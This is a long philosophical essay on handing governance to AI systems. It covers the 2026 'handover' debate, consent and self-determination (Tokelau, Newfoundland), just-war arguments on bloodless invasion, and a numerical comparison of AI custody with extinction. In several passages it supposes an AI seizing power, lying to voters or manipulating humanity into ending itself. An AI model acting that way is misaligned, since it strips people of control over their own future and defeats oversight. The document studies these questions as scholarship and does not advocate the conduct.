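In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence was safe, the signatories would still want the public to accept it first.

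The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured the existing approach of fast development with little regulation. The poll is good evidence that the companies lacked public support in the United States, but it does not show what people in Indonesia or Nigeria thought.

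The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, supported by a broad coalition of organisations and public figures, comes closer to humanity's claim to govern itself. One clause requires that AI development not irreversibly limit humanity's agency over its future. This would rule out permanent AI custody even if the AI governed well, and would also cover a gradual loss that nobody planned. Neither document binds anyone, and neither specifies who counts as the public or how to measure its support. A survey in which 70 per cent of people said they felt relaxed about AI might count as buy-in, but it would not mean they had agreed to give up final authority.

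### The handover dispute

In October 2026 Alexander published "Against Against Handover", a defence of deliberately putting AI in charge. Its central distinction, according to Parekh's *'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), is between successionists and supporters of handover. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first, and think AI systems with the right values might serve those interests best if they held power. Alexander finds this second view plausible and describes five versions of it, which he calls "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God".

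Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the last. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they wanted, Alexander would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He asks why people should not tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This is appealing because even a human ruler with good values gets tired, makes mistakes and may leave power to an incompetent heir, while an AI might have none of these problems.

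The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives a fuller argument for the same conclusion. AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim at virtue, which evolution did not. They could also be far more intelligent, and could respond to threats that develop too fast for any parliament. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI is not scheming, have seen it do well at smaller tasks such as running a company, and have consulted it for a period on important decisions. Electing representatives already hands power to others, and on this view handing it to wise machines could be better still. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, which is the main reason people trust them with power.

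*AI 2040* proposes a more limited handover. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then spend the next decade using AI systems about as able as the best human experts to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the handover in *Introducing Plan A*. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, governments give them the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the policy layer. An American president would still decide on taxes and schools, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AI gets the final say here because the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war and the collapse of the agreement itself, would come from badly behaved humans.

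An AI that did only this would take rather little from humanity. In the scenario, though, superintelligent AI systems also work out what they can of philosophy and help to plan humanity's future among the stars "in consultation with human governments". Advisers that held the weapons and that nobody could outargue might end up with much more than the sovereignty layer. The process that leads there is also not very democratic. Two countries with about a fifth of the world's people run the agreement, and Alexander describes the others as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

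Teslo's reply, published in November, is partly about consent. She can't see what democracy would mean after a handover, or what part the consent of most of humanity would play. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. The "our" in Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" could mean eight billion people or a few dozen researchers in San Francisco. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

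Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the researcher Jan Leike have denied wanting a handover. He thinks Amodei's denial fits his other public statements, but Williams is unconvinced because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recalls a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by God in a box", although Mowshowitz doubts that it went fully through corporate approval.

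Mowshowitz thinks this argument about intentions misses a more serious problem. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, hopes people can stay in control by using trusted AI systems to monitor others, but this requires limiting the speed of progress, and he doesn't know how to do that. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is worse, except not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, a public that wants both superintelligence and lasting human control may not be able to have both.

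It would also make any consent suspect. Teslo's acquaintance at an AI lab accepts handover only because he sees no better option left. If a man starts a fire in a woman's house, or sells the petrol for it, and she then signs the house over to him in return for a ladder, her signature gives him no right to the house. Likewise, developers who race until handover is the only way to survive could not afterwards cite a vote for it as proof that humanity had freely agreed.

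### Peoples that chose dependence

A free choice to depend on others can still be valid. The day after it condemned colonialism in Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, which lists three ways a territory can become fully self-governing. It can become an independent state, associate freely with one, or integrate with one.

The rules on free association and integration leave a people with either the freedom to leave or an equal say in government. A people must choose free association voluntarily, through an informed and democratic process, and must remain free to change its status later. The Cook Islands have been in free association with New Zealand since 1965 and could end the arrangement by amending their own constitution. Integration need not include a right to leave, but the people must enter it with full knowledge of the change, after an impartial vote of all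 adults, and must receive equal citizenship and an equal chance to take part in government at every level.

Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 inhabitants, voted twice on whether to move from New Zealand's administration to free association with it. New Zealand favoured the change, and UN observers watched both votes. Tokelau's own assembly had required a two-thirds majority for it to pass.

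| Vote | In favour | Valid votes | Share in favour | Votes short of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 349 | 581 | 60.1% | 39 |
| October 2007 | 446 | 692 | 64.5% | 16 |

Tokelau therefore stayed a New Zealand territory. Some islanders worried that New Zealand might support them less if they governed themselves, which is a sensible reason to prefer dependence. But most of those who voted wanted to end it, so Tokelauans as a body chose dependence only in the sense that they followed a rule their own representatives had made. The result also depended on who could vote, and the several thousand Tokelauans living in New Zealand, far more than lived on the atolls, could not.

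Newfoundland went further and gave up self-government it already had. In 1933, when it was a dominion like Canada and could not pay its debts, its legislature asked Britain to suspend its constitution, without holding a referendum. From 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed in London ran the country. Britain had promised to restore self-government at the people's request once Newfoundland could support itself. In a 1948 referendum, 52.3 per cent of voters chose union with Canada over a return to self-government.

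Newfoundland's handover of self-government to Britain is probably the closest thing in modern history to a handover to AI, and it ended tolerably well. But it ended because Britain kept its word. Newfoundlanders could do little to force Britain to, although Britain had voters, allies and a reputation to consider. If an AI changed its mind after a handover, humanity would be in a much worse position because people would have nobody to appeal to.

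### What humanity's consent would require

The voters would have to be the people whose future is at stake. A simple world referendum would not be enough, because seven countries contain about half the world's people and could approve a handover against the wishes of nearly everyone in the other 180 or so. That might be acceptable for a decision about Mars, which belongs to everyone, but not for one about Kenya's power stations. A majority of non-Kenyans has no more right to give those away than French voters have to annex Libya. A handover that covered both kinds of decision would need the agreement of humanity as a whole and of each people whose own affairs the AI would control.

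Requiring every country's consent could give a single country a veto over everyone else. One way to avoid this is for the AI to govern only common matters and the countries that have agreed. If its rule could not coexist with a few self-governing countries, it would require authority over them that other countries had no right to grant.

How large the majority should be depends on what it would decide. Tokelau's assembly required two-thirds for a change that would have left the islanders free to change their status again, so it would be strange to accept 51 per cent for a change that no later vote could undo. In its opinion on Quebec, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to name a figure but insisted on a clear majority on a clear question. A very high threshold, though, lets a minority keep everyone in a situation that most people want to leave, as happened in Tokelau. If doing without an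 AI's protection were extremely dangerous, this could do enormous harm. But people can meet a particular danger by giving an AI limited powers for a limited time.

Voters would also have to know what they were agreeing to. A patient can consent to an operation without understanding surgery, because other surgeons can check the plan and the hospital answers for mistakes. Nobody could check a superintelligence's plans, except perhaps other AI systems with similar faults. The tests Bentham's Bulldog proposes would help, but an AI's good conduct while people can switch it off is imperfect evidence of how it will behave once they can't. If AI systems also write most of what people read about the vote, voters may have no independent source of information about the candidate.

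Permanent custody is hardest to reconcile with the right to withdraw. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because we let people make their own choices out of respect for their freedom, and this choice ends it. A defender of handover can reply that people rightly bind themselves in smaller ways, as when they marry or write a constitution that is hard to amend. Newfoundland also can't simply vote itself out of Canada, but its people got seats in Canada's parliament in return and can vote against any government they dislike. People under permanent custody would have no such share in government, and no way to leave, as the Cook Islands have.

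A permanent handover to AI would also bind people who haven't been born. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that no generation could bind the next, and calculated that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. Few countries have tried this, and most manage without it because later generations can repeal what they dislike, which they couldn't do after a permanent handover. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people already hand the future to descendants whose values will differ from theirs. But descendants take over from people who are dying, whereas an AI would take over from people who are still alive and from their descendants as well. If people in 2040 refuse a handover, people in 2060 can still accept one, as long as civilization survives that long, but they couldn't undo a permanent one that had already been accepted.

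A handover that met all these conditions would limit the AI's powers, have the agreement of each people it covered, give them reliable information, and let them vote regularly on whether to continue. People could then remove the AI, so they would not be living under AI custody. Someone who thinks one generation may bind all its successors can reject this conclusion, but it is hard to see what would give that generation the authority.

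Consent would fail to excuse custody under a misaligned AI for much simpler reasons. An AI that seized power would not have asked for anyone's consent. If people had voted for it because they thought it benevolent, they would have agreed to something other than what they got, like the Maori chiefs who signed one text of the Treaty of Waitangi while the British relied on another. It would matter little whether the AI had lied to them or its makers had honestly misjudged it, because the voters would be equally wrong about what they were accepting. Later approval might count for something on Stilz's account, but people who learned of the mistake would have no way to withdraw that approval.

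### The claims of AI systems

Humanity's right to govern itself would not include a right to govern everyone else. The right of the French to govern France never entitled them to govern Algeria. If AI systems can suffer, or have lives that matter for their own sake, then humans creating them by the billion, working them without limit and deleting them when convenient could be a worse case of alien rule than AI custody.

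Bentham's Bulldog makes this a central argument for handover. Nearly all the minds that ever exist may be digital, and if so, humans can keep control indefinitely only by denying most of the population a say. On this view, people should give AI systems political rights, and an electorate that includes them would eventually make nearly all the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which humans keep unfettered control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens elsewhere.

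The argument does not establish that AI systems should have the final say over human affairs, even if they have a strong claim to govern themselves and to share in common decisions. Similarly, India's larger population does not give Indians the final say over Sri Lanka's affairs. One person, one vote also works badly when voters can copy themselves, because a party of AI systems that was losing an election could win it by creating a billion new members. Humans and AI systems would do better to share power as separate groups, with some matters reserved to each, than to vote as a single electorate. The compromise over space has this form, but it would differ from custody only if humans agreed to it freely.

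In the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should live together and when they should share power. He is wary of humans concluding that they must control everything because AI systems might want something different. Humans already have norms for living with people whose values they don't share, such as tolerance, property and respect for boundaries, and Carlsmith thinks they should take these norms seriously with AI systems too. By the same norms, it is wrong for an AI to kill people or take what is theirs, whatever it wants to do with the proceeds. This view fits the complaint against custody well, because humans can make that complaint without claiming that their own values should rule the universe.

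It also raises a problem for people who want to keep AI systems under control for now. They would withhold power from a group of minds until it had shown that it could be trusted, and they would be the judges of that. This is uncomfortably close to what the League of Nations called a sacred trust. One difference is that the colonial powers claimed to rule for their subjects' own good, whereas humans have reason to fear what an untested AI might do to others. Doctors may quarantine a healthy-looking traveller for the same kind of reason. But a quarantine has to be no longer or harsher than the danger requires, and there has to be some test that the traveller can pass. If humans never devised such a test for AI, or made it harder whenever an AI was about to pass, AI systems with moral standing could make much the same complaint against humanity that Namibians made against South Africa.

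## How much the loss weighs against lives

People who agree that AI custody wrongs humanity could still disagree about how many lives they may risk to prevent it. The fullest debate on this kind of question is about national defence, specifically whether a people may kill invaders who want only political control and would harm nobody who submitted. Much of that debate appears in *The Morality of Defensive War* (2014), a collection edited by the philosophers Cécile Fabre and Seth Lazar.

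John Steinbeck's novella *The Moon is Down* (1942) describes such an invasion. The invaders want a town's coal, and their colonel, who considers himself more an engineer than a soldier, hopes the miners will simply keep working. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, McMahan calls this "lesser aggression", in which invaders use violence only to gain land, resources or political control, and would prefer not to use it at all. He excludes occupations with martial law, curfews or tight restrictions on emigration. The category fits AI custody quite well, because people would keep their local freedoms.

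### The bloodless invasion

Most people think a country may fight such invaders. In theory its defence must be proportionate to the threat, but Rodin, in *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, argues that governments and many theorists treat a state's survival as having almost infinite value. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were both ready to fight a nuclear war that would have destroyed most life on Earth rather than lose their sovereignty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival was at stake. If a state's survival is worth that much, defending self-rule can justify risking every life, though a war that killed everyone would also end self-rule.

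The opposing argument, known as the bloodless invasion argument, comes from earlier books by Rodin and Richard Norman. Lazar sets it out in detail in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*.

1. Killing in war is justified only if the same killing would be justified in ordinary life.
2. In ordinary life, people may kill someone who is not to blame for a threat only to protect vital interests, such as life, limb or freedom from slavery.
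3. No country can repel an invasion without killing many people who are not to blame for it, including civilians.
4. Some invaders threaten only political control, which is not a vital interest.

It follows that a country may not go to war against such invaders.

Lazar supports the fourth step with a case about voting. Suppose that on every election day a woman innocently has an accident outside a man's house and blocks his way to the polling station. He never gets to vote, but it still seems wrong for him to harm her to clear the road. This matters for AI custody because disenfranchisement is most of what humanity would lose. The cases differ, though, in that the man's neighbours still elect a government, whereas nobody would elect the AI.

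Rodin accepts the argument's conclusion and compares states with Cadbury, the chocolate company that a Quaker founded in 1824. It built its workers a model village with gardens, and one employee said people there would "bleed purple", the colour of its wrappers. In 2010 the American food company Kraft took over Cadbury and closed a factory it had said it would keep, cutting 400 jobs. Nobody suggested killing anyone to keep Cadbury independent. Rodin thinks killing would have been wrong even if Kraft had used fraud and nothing else could have stopped the takeover. If a long shared history and a distinctive way of life don't justify killing for Cadbury, he sees no reason they should for a state. Democracy doesn't explain the difference either, because nobody would fight a war for the John Lewis Partnership, a retailer owned by its employees.

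The comparison is less persuasive when applied to humanity. Cadbury's workers could look for other jobs, and as British voters they could demand a law against such takeovers. People under AI custody could not leave, and they would have no larger community to help them.

One reply to Rodin is that invaders do threaten lives, because they will shoot people who resist. John Locke argued that you may kill a robber who threatens your life to get your money, even though the money alone would not justify killing him. Lazar thinks this reasoning is circular when the invaders would use lethal force only to defend themselves. Suppose a man is insulting you and would try to kill you only if you tried to kill him. The fact that he would fight back can't justify killing him, because he would be responding to your unjustified attack.

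Rodin goes further and treats the invaders' threat as a reason not to resist. He imagines that an armed man moves into your house indefinitely, eats your food and makes your family do all the work. You could defeat him, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin suspects that most people would think it wrong to resist unless the man was likely to kill someone anyway. The man would bear most of the blame for the child's death, but you could foresee it, and you owe your child special care. Rodin admits that the example exaggerates the harm of both occupation and resistance, since few families in an occupied country have a soldier living off them and only some would lose a child in a war.

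Rodin thinks political control alone doesn't justify killing anyone. He wants countries to develop other ways of preventing and deflecting this kind of aggression rather than simply surrender.

Fighting an AI would avoid some of the usual harms of war. McMahan stresses that the soldiers who die in wars are mostly in their twenties, have often been deceived by their governments, and leave behind parents, partners and small children. Machines guarding a power station have no families, and unless the machines have moral standing, people could destroy them without killing anybody. But people might still die when hospitals lost power, and the AI might take reprisals. McMahan distinguishes "narrow" proportionality, which concerns harm to people who have made themselves liable to it, from "wide" proportionality, which concerns harm to everyone else. Almost all the harm to people from fighting an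 AI would be of the wide kind, which is harder to justify.

### Defences of resistance

Some philosophers think the moral rules for killing in everyday life can also justify fighting for political independence against purely political aggression. Renzo (2016), in *Political Self-Determination and Wars of National Defense*, names Fabre, Helen Frowe and McMahan as defenders of this view.

Fabre and McMahan argue that a country that lets political aggressors in leaves itself open to worse treatment later. Lazar considers this speculative in ordinary wars, because the soldiers now crossing the border may have little to do with what happens years later. The argument is much stronger against an AI, because people who have lost control of energy and weapons can't defend themselves if the AI later stops caring whether they live. They might therefore be justified in running considerable risks to prevent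 a takeover, but mainly to protect their lives. If they somehow knew that the AI would always be gentle, they would no longer have this reason, though losing self-government would still be a distinct wrong.

Another argument is that although one person's interest in self-government doesn't justify killing, the combined interests of 50 million people might. Lazar objects that larger countries would then have a stronger right to kill. In a war over disputed land, India would be justified in killing more innocent people on the other side than Pakistan would, because India had 1.2 billion people when he wrote and Pakistan had 200 million.

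This objection does not threaten humanity's joint right, even though on Raz's account the number of people involved helps to create such a right. That number can put others under a duty without giving anyone permission to kill. For example, pedestrians with a joint right to a walkway may not kill a mayor who refuses to build it.

Renzo thinks that the arguments of Fabre, Frowe and McMahan all fail, and appeals instead to the value of political self-determination. In work on colonialism, Renzo argues that people have an interest in making decisions together. If that is right, invaders threaten something important even when they would spare everyone who surrendered, and a people could be justified in causing some innocent deaths to keep its self-rule. There would be a limit on how many, because Renzo also holds that other considerations can outweigh self-determination.

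Lazar reaches a similar view by elimination. If countries may resist a bloodless invasion, as most people believe, and individual interests can't explain why, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in a good that belongs to the community as a whole. That good would have to be important enough to justify killing innocent people, and Lazar warns that appeals to collective goods have enabled some of history's worst atrocities. The community would also have to be valuable enough to be worth fighting for, but it would not have to be more valuable than its enemy. If this is right, humans could defend their self-rule without showing that an AI's civilization would be worse than theirs. Lazar doesn't say how many lives such a good could be worth.

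McMahan holds that whether a war against lesser aggression is justified depends on what is at stake and how many people would die. It would be wrong, for example, for the United States to kill tens of thousands of Mexican conscripts to keep a few barren acres that were sacred to Mexicans. In the Falklands War of 1982, a harder case, about 650 Argentines died after Argentina seized the islands from Britain. Only 1,800 people lived there, and a change of sovereignty would probably have had little effect on their daily lives. McMahan thinks there is a serious question whether Britain's response was proportionate, and asks whether killing 10,000 or 100,000 Argentines would have been.

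*Against the Odds*, an essay on the war in Ukraine, similarly finds no principled objection to Ukrainian resistance but argues that military and civilian casualties count. But the war is a poor test of how much self-rule alone is worth, because Russian forces have also killed people who did not resist.

### How strong humanity's claim is

How much a loss of self-rule weighs also depends on which group has lost it. McMahan (1996) argues in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* that self-rule is very important for people who share a culture or political commitments and want to build a common life. He argues that it has no importance for left-handed people as a group, or for the Swedes and the Japanese taken together.

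McMahan imagines two communities, the Alphas and the Betas, who live intermingled in one country and are fighting for control of it. Each community may be closely united, but the two together share only a territory and institutions. Their combined claim to govern themselves is therefore the weakest of the three, and outsiders who intervene do not necessarily violate any right the whole population shares.

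Humanity is more like the Alphas and Betas combined than like either alone. By McMahan's standard, its loss of self-rule would matter less than humanity's size suggests, and perhaps less than what Kenyans or Swedes would lose as separate peoples. But McMahan gives priority to the separate claims of the Alphas and the Betas because they conflict with the combined claim. Under AI custody, the claims of peoples and of humanity would not conflict, because they cover different matters and the AI would override both.

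McMahan also treats self-determination as a matter of degree. A group may have its own state, control the parts of its common life that matter most to it, or give all its members a share in government. He regards control as the core of self-determination. Under AI custody, people would keep their states and elections but lose much of their control, so they would lose a large part of their self-determination but not all.

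Individual rights limit the claim as well. A parent may be within her rights when she punishes her child somewhat too harshly, but other people may step in if she goes much further. McMahan thinks a political community's right to run its own affairs has similar limits. Michael Walzer, whose work on war he criticises, holds that outsiders who stop a massacre override the community's right for something more important. McMahan thinks they don't override the right, because it never covered massacre. An AI would therefore not violate humanity's right by stepping in to stop a genocide, but doing so would not entitle it to stay in power.

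People haven't always ranked self-rule above good government either. McMahan cites the philosopher Christopher Morris, who argues that most peoples before the twentieth century lived under foreign rulers, and mostly preferred just and efficient foreigners to bad rulers of their own. McMahan thinks the opposite attitude is typical of the period after colonialism. In Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians*, for example, an opponent of the Haitian dictator François Duvalier says he might still fight for him against American marines, because "At least he's Haitian." Morris's claim is some evidence against giving self-rule enormous weight. But most of the people he describes had no say under native kings either, so they had little self-rule to lose.

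### Custody compared with extinction

Once an AI had custody of civilization, armed resistance would almost certainly fail. The practical choice between self-government and lives therefore comes earlier, when people decide which risks to take. To make it, they need to compare AI custody with extinction.

Let g stand for how bad it is that humanity loses its self-rule. Let h stand for everything else that is bad about custody, and D for everything else that is bad about extinction. If free survival counts as zero, then:

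Badness of custody = h + g

Badness of extinction = D + g

Both custody and extinction include g, the loss of self-rule, because dead people can't govern themselves, so the size of g can't make custody the worse outcome. Custody is worse only if h is greater than D, which it would not be under a gentle AI. The right to self-rule therefore gives people a reason to prefer free survival to custody, but no reason to prefer extinction to it.

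Someone might reply that g is larger under custody, because extinction wrongs only the people who die, while custody would wrong both the people alive now and their descendants. At the present birth rate, more than 120 billion people would be born under custody in a thousand years.

But fewer wrongs do not always make for a better outcome. If they did, France could have improved matters by sterilising every Algerian, since alien rule would have ended when its last subject died. No defender of self-determination would accept that. People born under foreign rule have a complaint about how others govern them, but they do not usually wish that nobody had been born. The reply does give a good reason to think that, compared with a thousand years of freedom, a thousand years of custody would be much worse than thirty.

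Some people would sincerely rather die than live under AI rule. McMahan allows that the deaths of soldiers who freely volunteer may not count against a war, but the deaths of soldiers whom the state orders to fight do count. Similarly, people who prefer death to AI rule may risk their own lives, but they can't make that choice for their neighbours or their neighbours' children.

The comparison also depends on what makes extinction bad. Recent work distinguishes between the suffering and early deaths that make dying out bad and the further losses once nobody is left. Some philosophers think only dying out can be bad. Jan Narveson sees nothing bad about humanity ending if everyone freely decides not to have children, but Henry Sidgwick thought such a choice would be the greatest of crimes. Derek Parfit held that going from 99 per cent of humanity dead to everyone dead would be a greater loss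 than going from peace to 99 per cent dead, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole future.

For people who agree with Parfit, D includes all the good lives that future people would have had. Custody is then usually far better than extinction, because it allows many of those lives to happen. But if most of the future's value lies in settling the galaxy, an AI that kept humans on Earth could destroy nearly as much value as extinction would. That value would be lost because fewer people would live, not because humans had lost self-rule. An AI that settled the galaxy with happy human subjects would avoid that loss but would still wrong them by denying them self-rule.

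The reply about surviving to be wronged is strongest on the view that extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves. Extinction would then mean eight billion deaths, whereas custody would wrong people for as long as it lasted. If being born under custody were a fifteenth as bad as an early death, 120 billion such births would be as bad as eight billion deaths. But some philosophers who hold this view are contractualists, who compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them together. For them, nobody who lives comfortably under an AI has as serious a complaint as someone it kills.

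Self-rule also matters to how humanity dies out. Suppose a very persuasive AI convinces everyone to stop having children, and the last people die of old age about 120 years later. Narveson would have no reason to object if the AI used only honest arguments. But if it manipulated people, even someone who cares only about how humanity dies out could object. Nobody would have suffered or died early, but the AI would have taken away the most important decision humanity could ever make.

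### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a government must choose between two ways of guarding against engineered diseases. Policy A leaves the work to humans, and its risk of extinction is one percentage point higher than policy B's. Policy B gives an AI wide powers over laboratories and energy, and its risk of custody is ten percentage points higher than policy A's. The policies are otherwise equally good.

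If extinction counts as 100 units of badness, the extra expected loss from policy A is 1 per cent of 100, or 1 unit. The extra expected loss from policy B is 10 per cent of the badness of custody. If custody is a tenth as bad as extinction, or 10 units, policy B's extra expected loss is also 1 unit, and neither policy is better. The government should choose A if custody is worse than that, and B if it is less bad.

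Now suppose that the harms of custody to individuals come to 6 units, and the wrong to humanity as a group comes to 8.

| How the government treats the group wrong | Custody | Extinction | Extra loss from A | Extra loss from B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits it | 6 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | B |
| Counts it under custody only | 14 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.40 | A |
| Counts it under both | 14 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.40 | A |

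Counting the group wrong changes the choice from B to A. The government should count it under extinction as well, because extinction also ends self-rule. This doesn't change the choice here, but it would if the group wrong were only 4.2 units. Custody would then count as 10.2 units, which is more than a tenth of extinction's 100 units without the group wrong but less than a tenth of its 104.2 units with it, so B would be the better policy.

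In general, policy A is better when 0.10(h + g) is greater than 0.01(D + g), which simplifies to:

g > (D − 10h) / 9

If the AI did no harm to individuals, h would be zero, and g would have to be more than a ninth of D to justify policy A. For someone who measures D by the deaths of eight billion people, choosing policy A for the sake of self-rule alone would therefore mean treating its loss as at least as bad as nearly 900 million deaths. The figure would be higher for someone who also counts other losses in D. A chance of recovering control later would favour policy B, because extinction would rule out any recovery.

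Anyone who agrees with Rodin that political control is not worth killing for would probably find 900 million deaths far too many. Someone who thinks Britain was right to fight for the Falklands might disagree. That war killed about 900 people, including 255 British servicemen. This was one death for every two islanders, whereas 900 million deaths would be one for every nine people on Earth. But Lazar's example of India and Pakistan is a reason not to scale up the value of self-rule by population. The risks also fall on different people, since almost everyone who died in the Falklands belonged to the armed forces, while policy A would put every child on Earth at risk.
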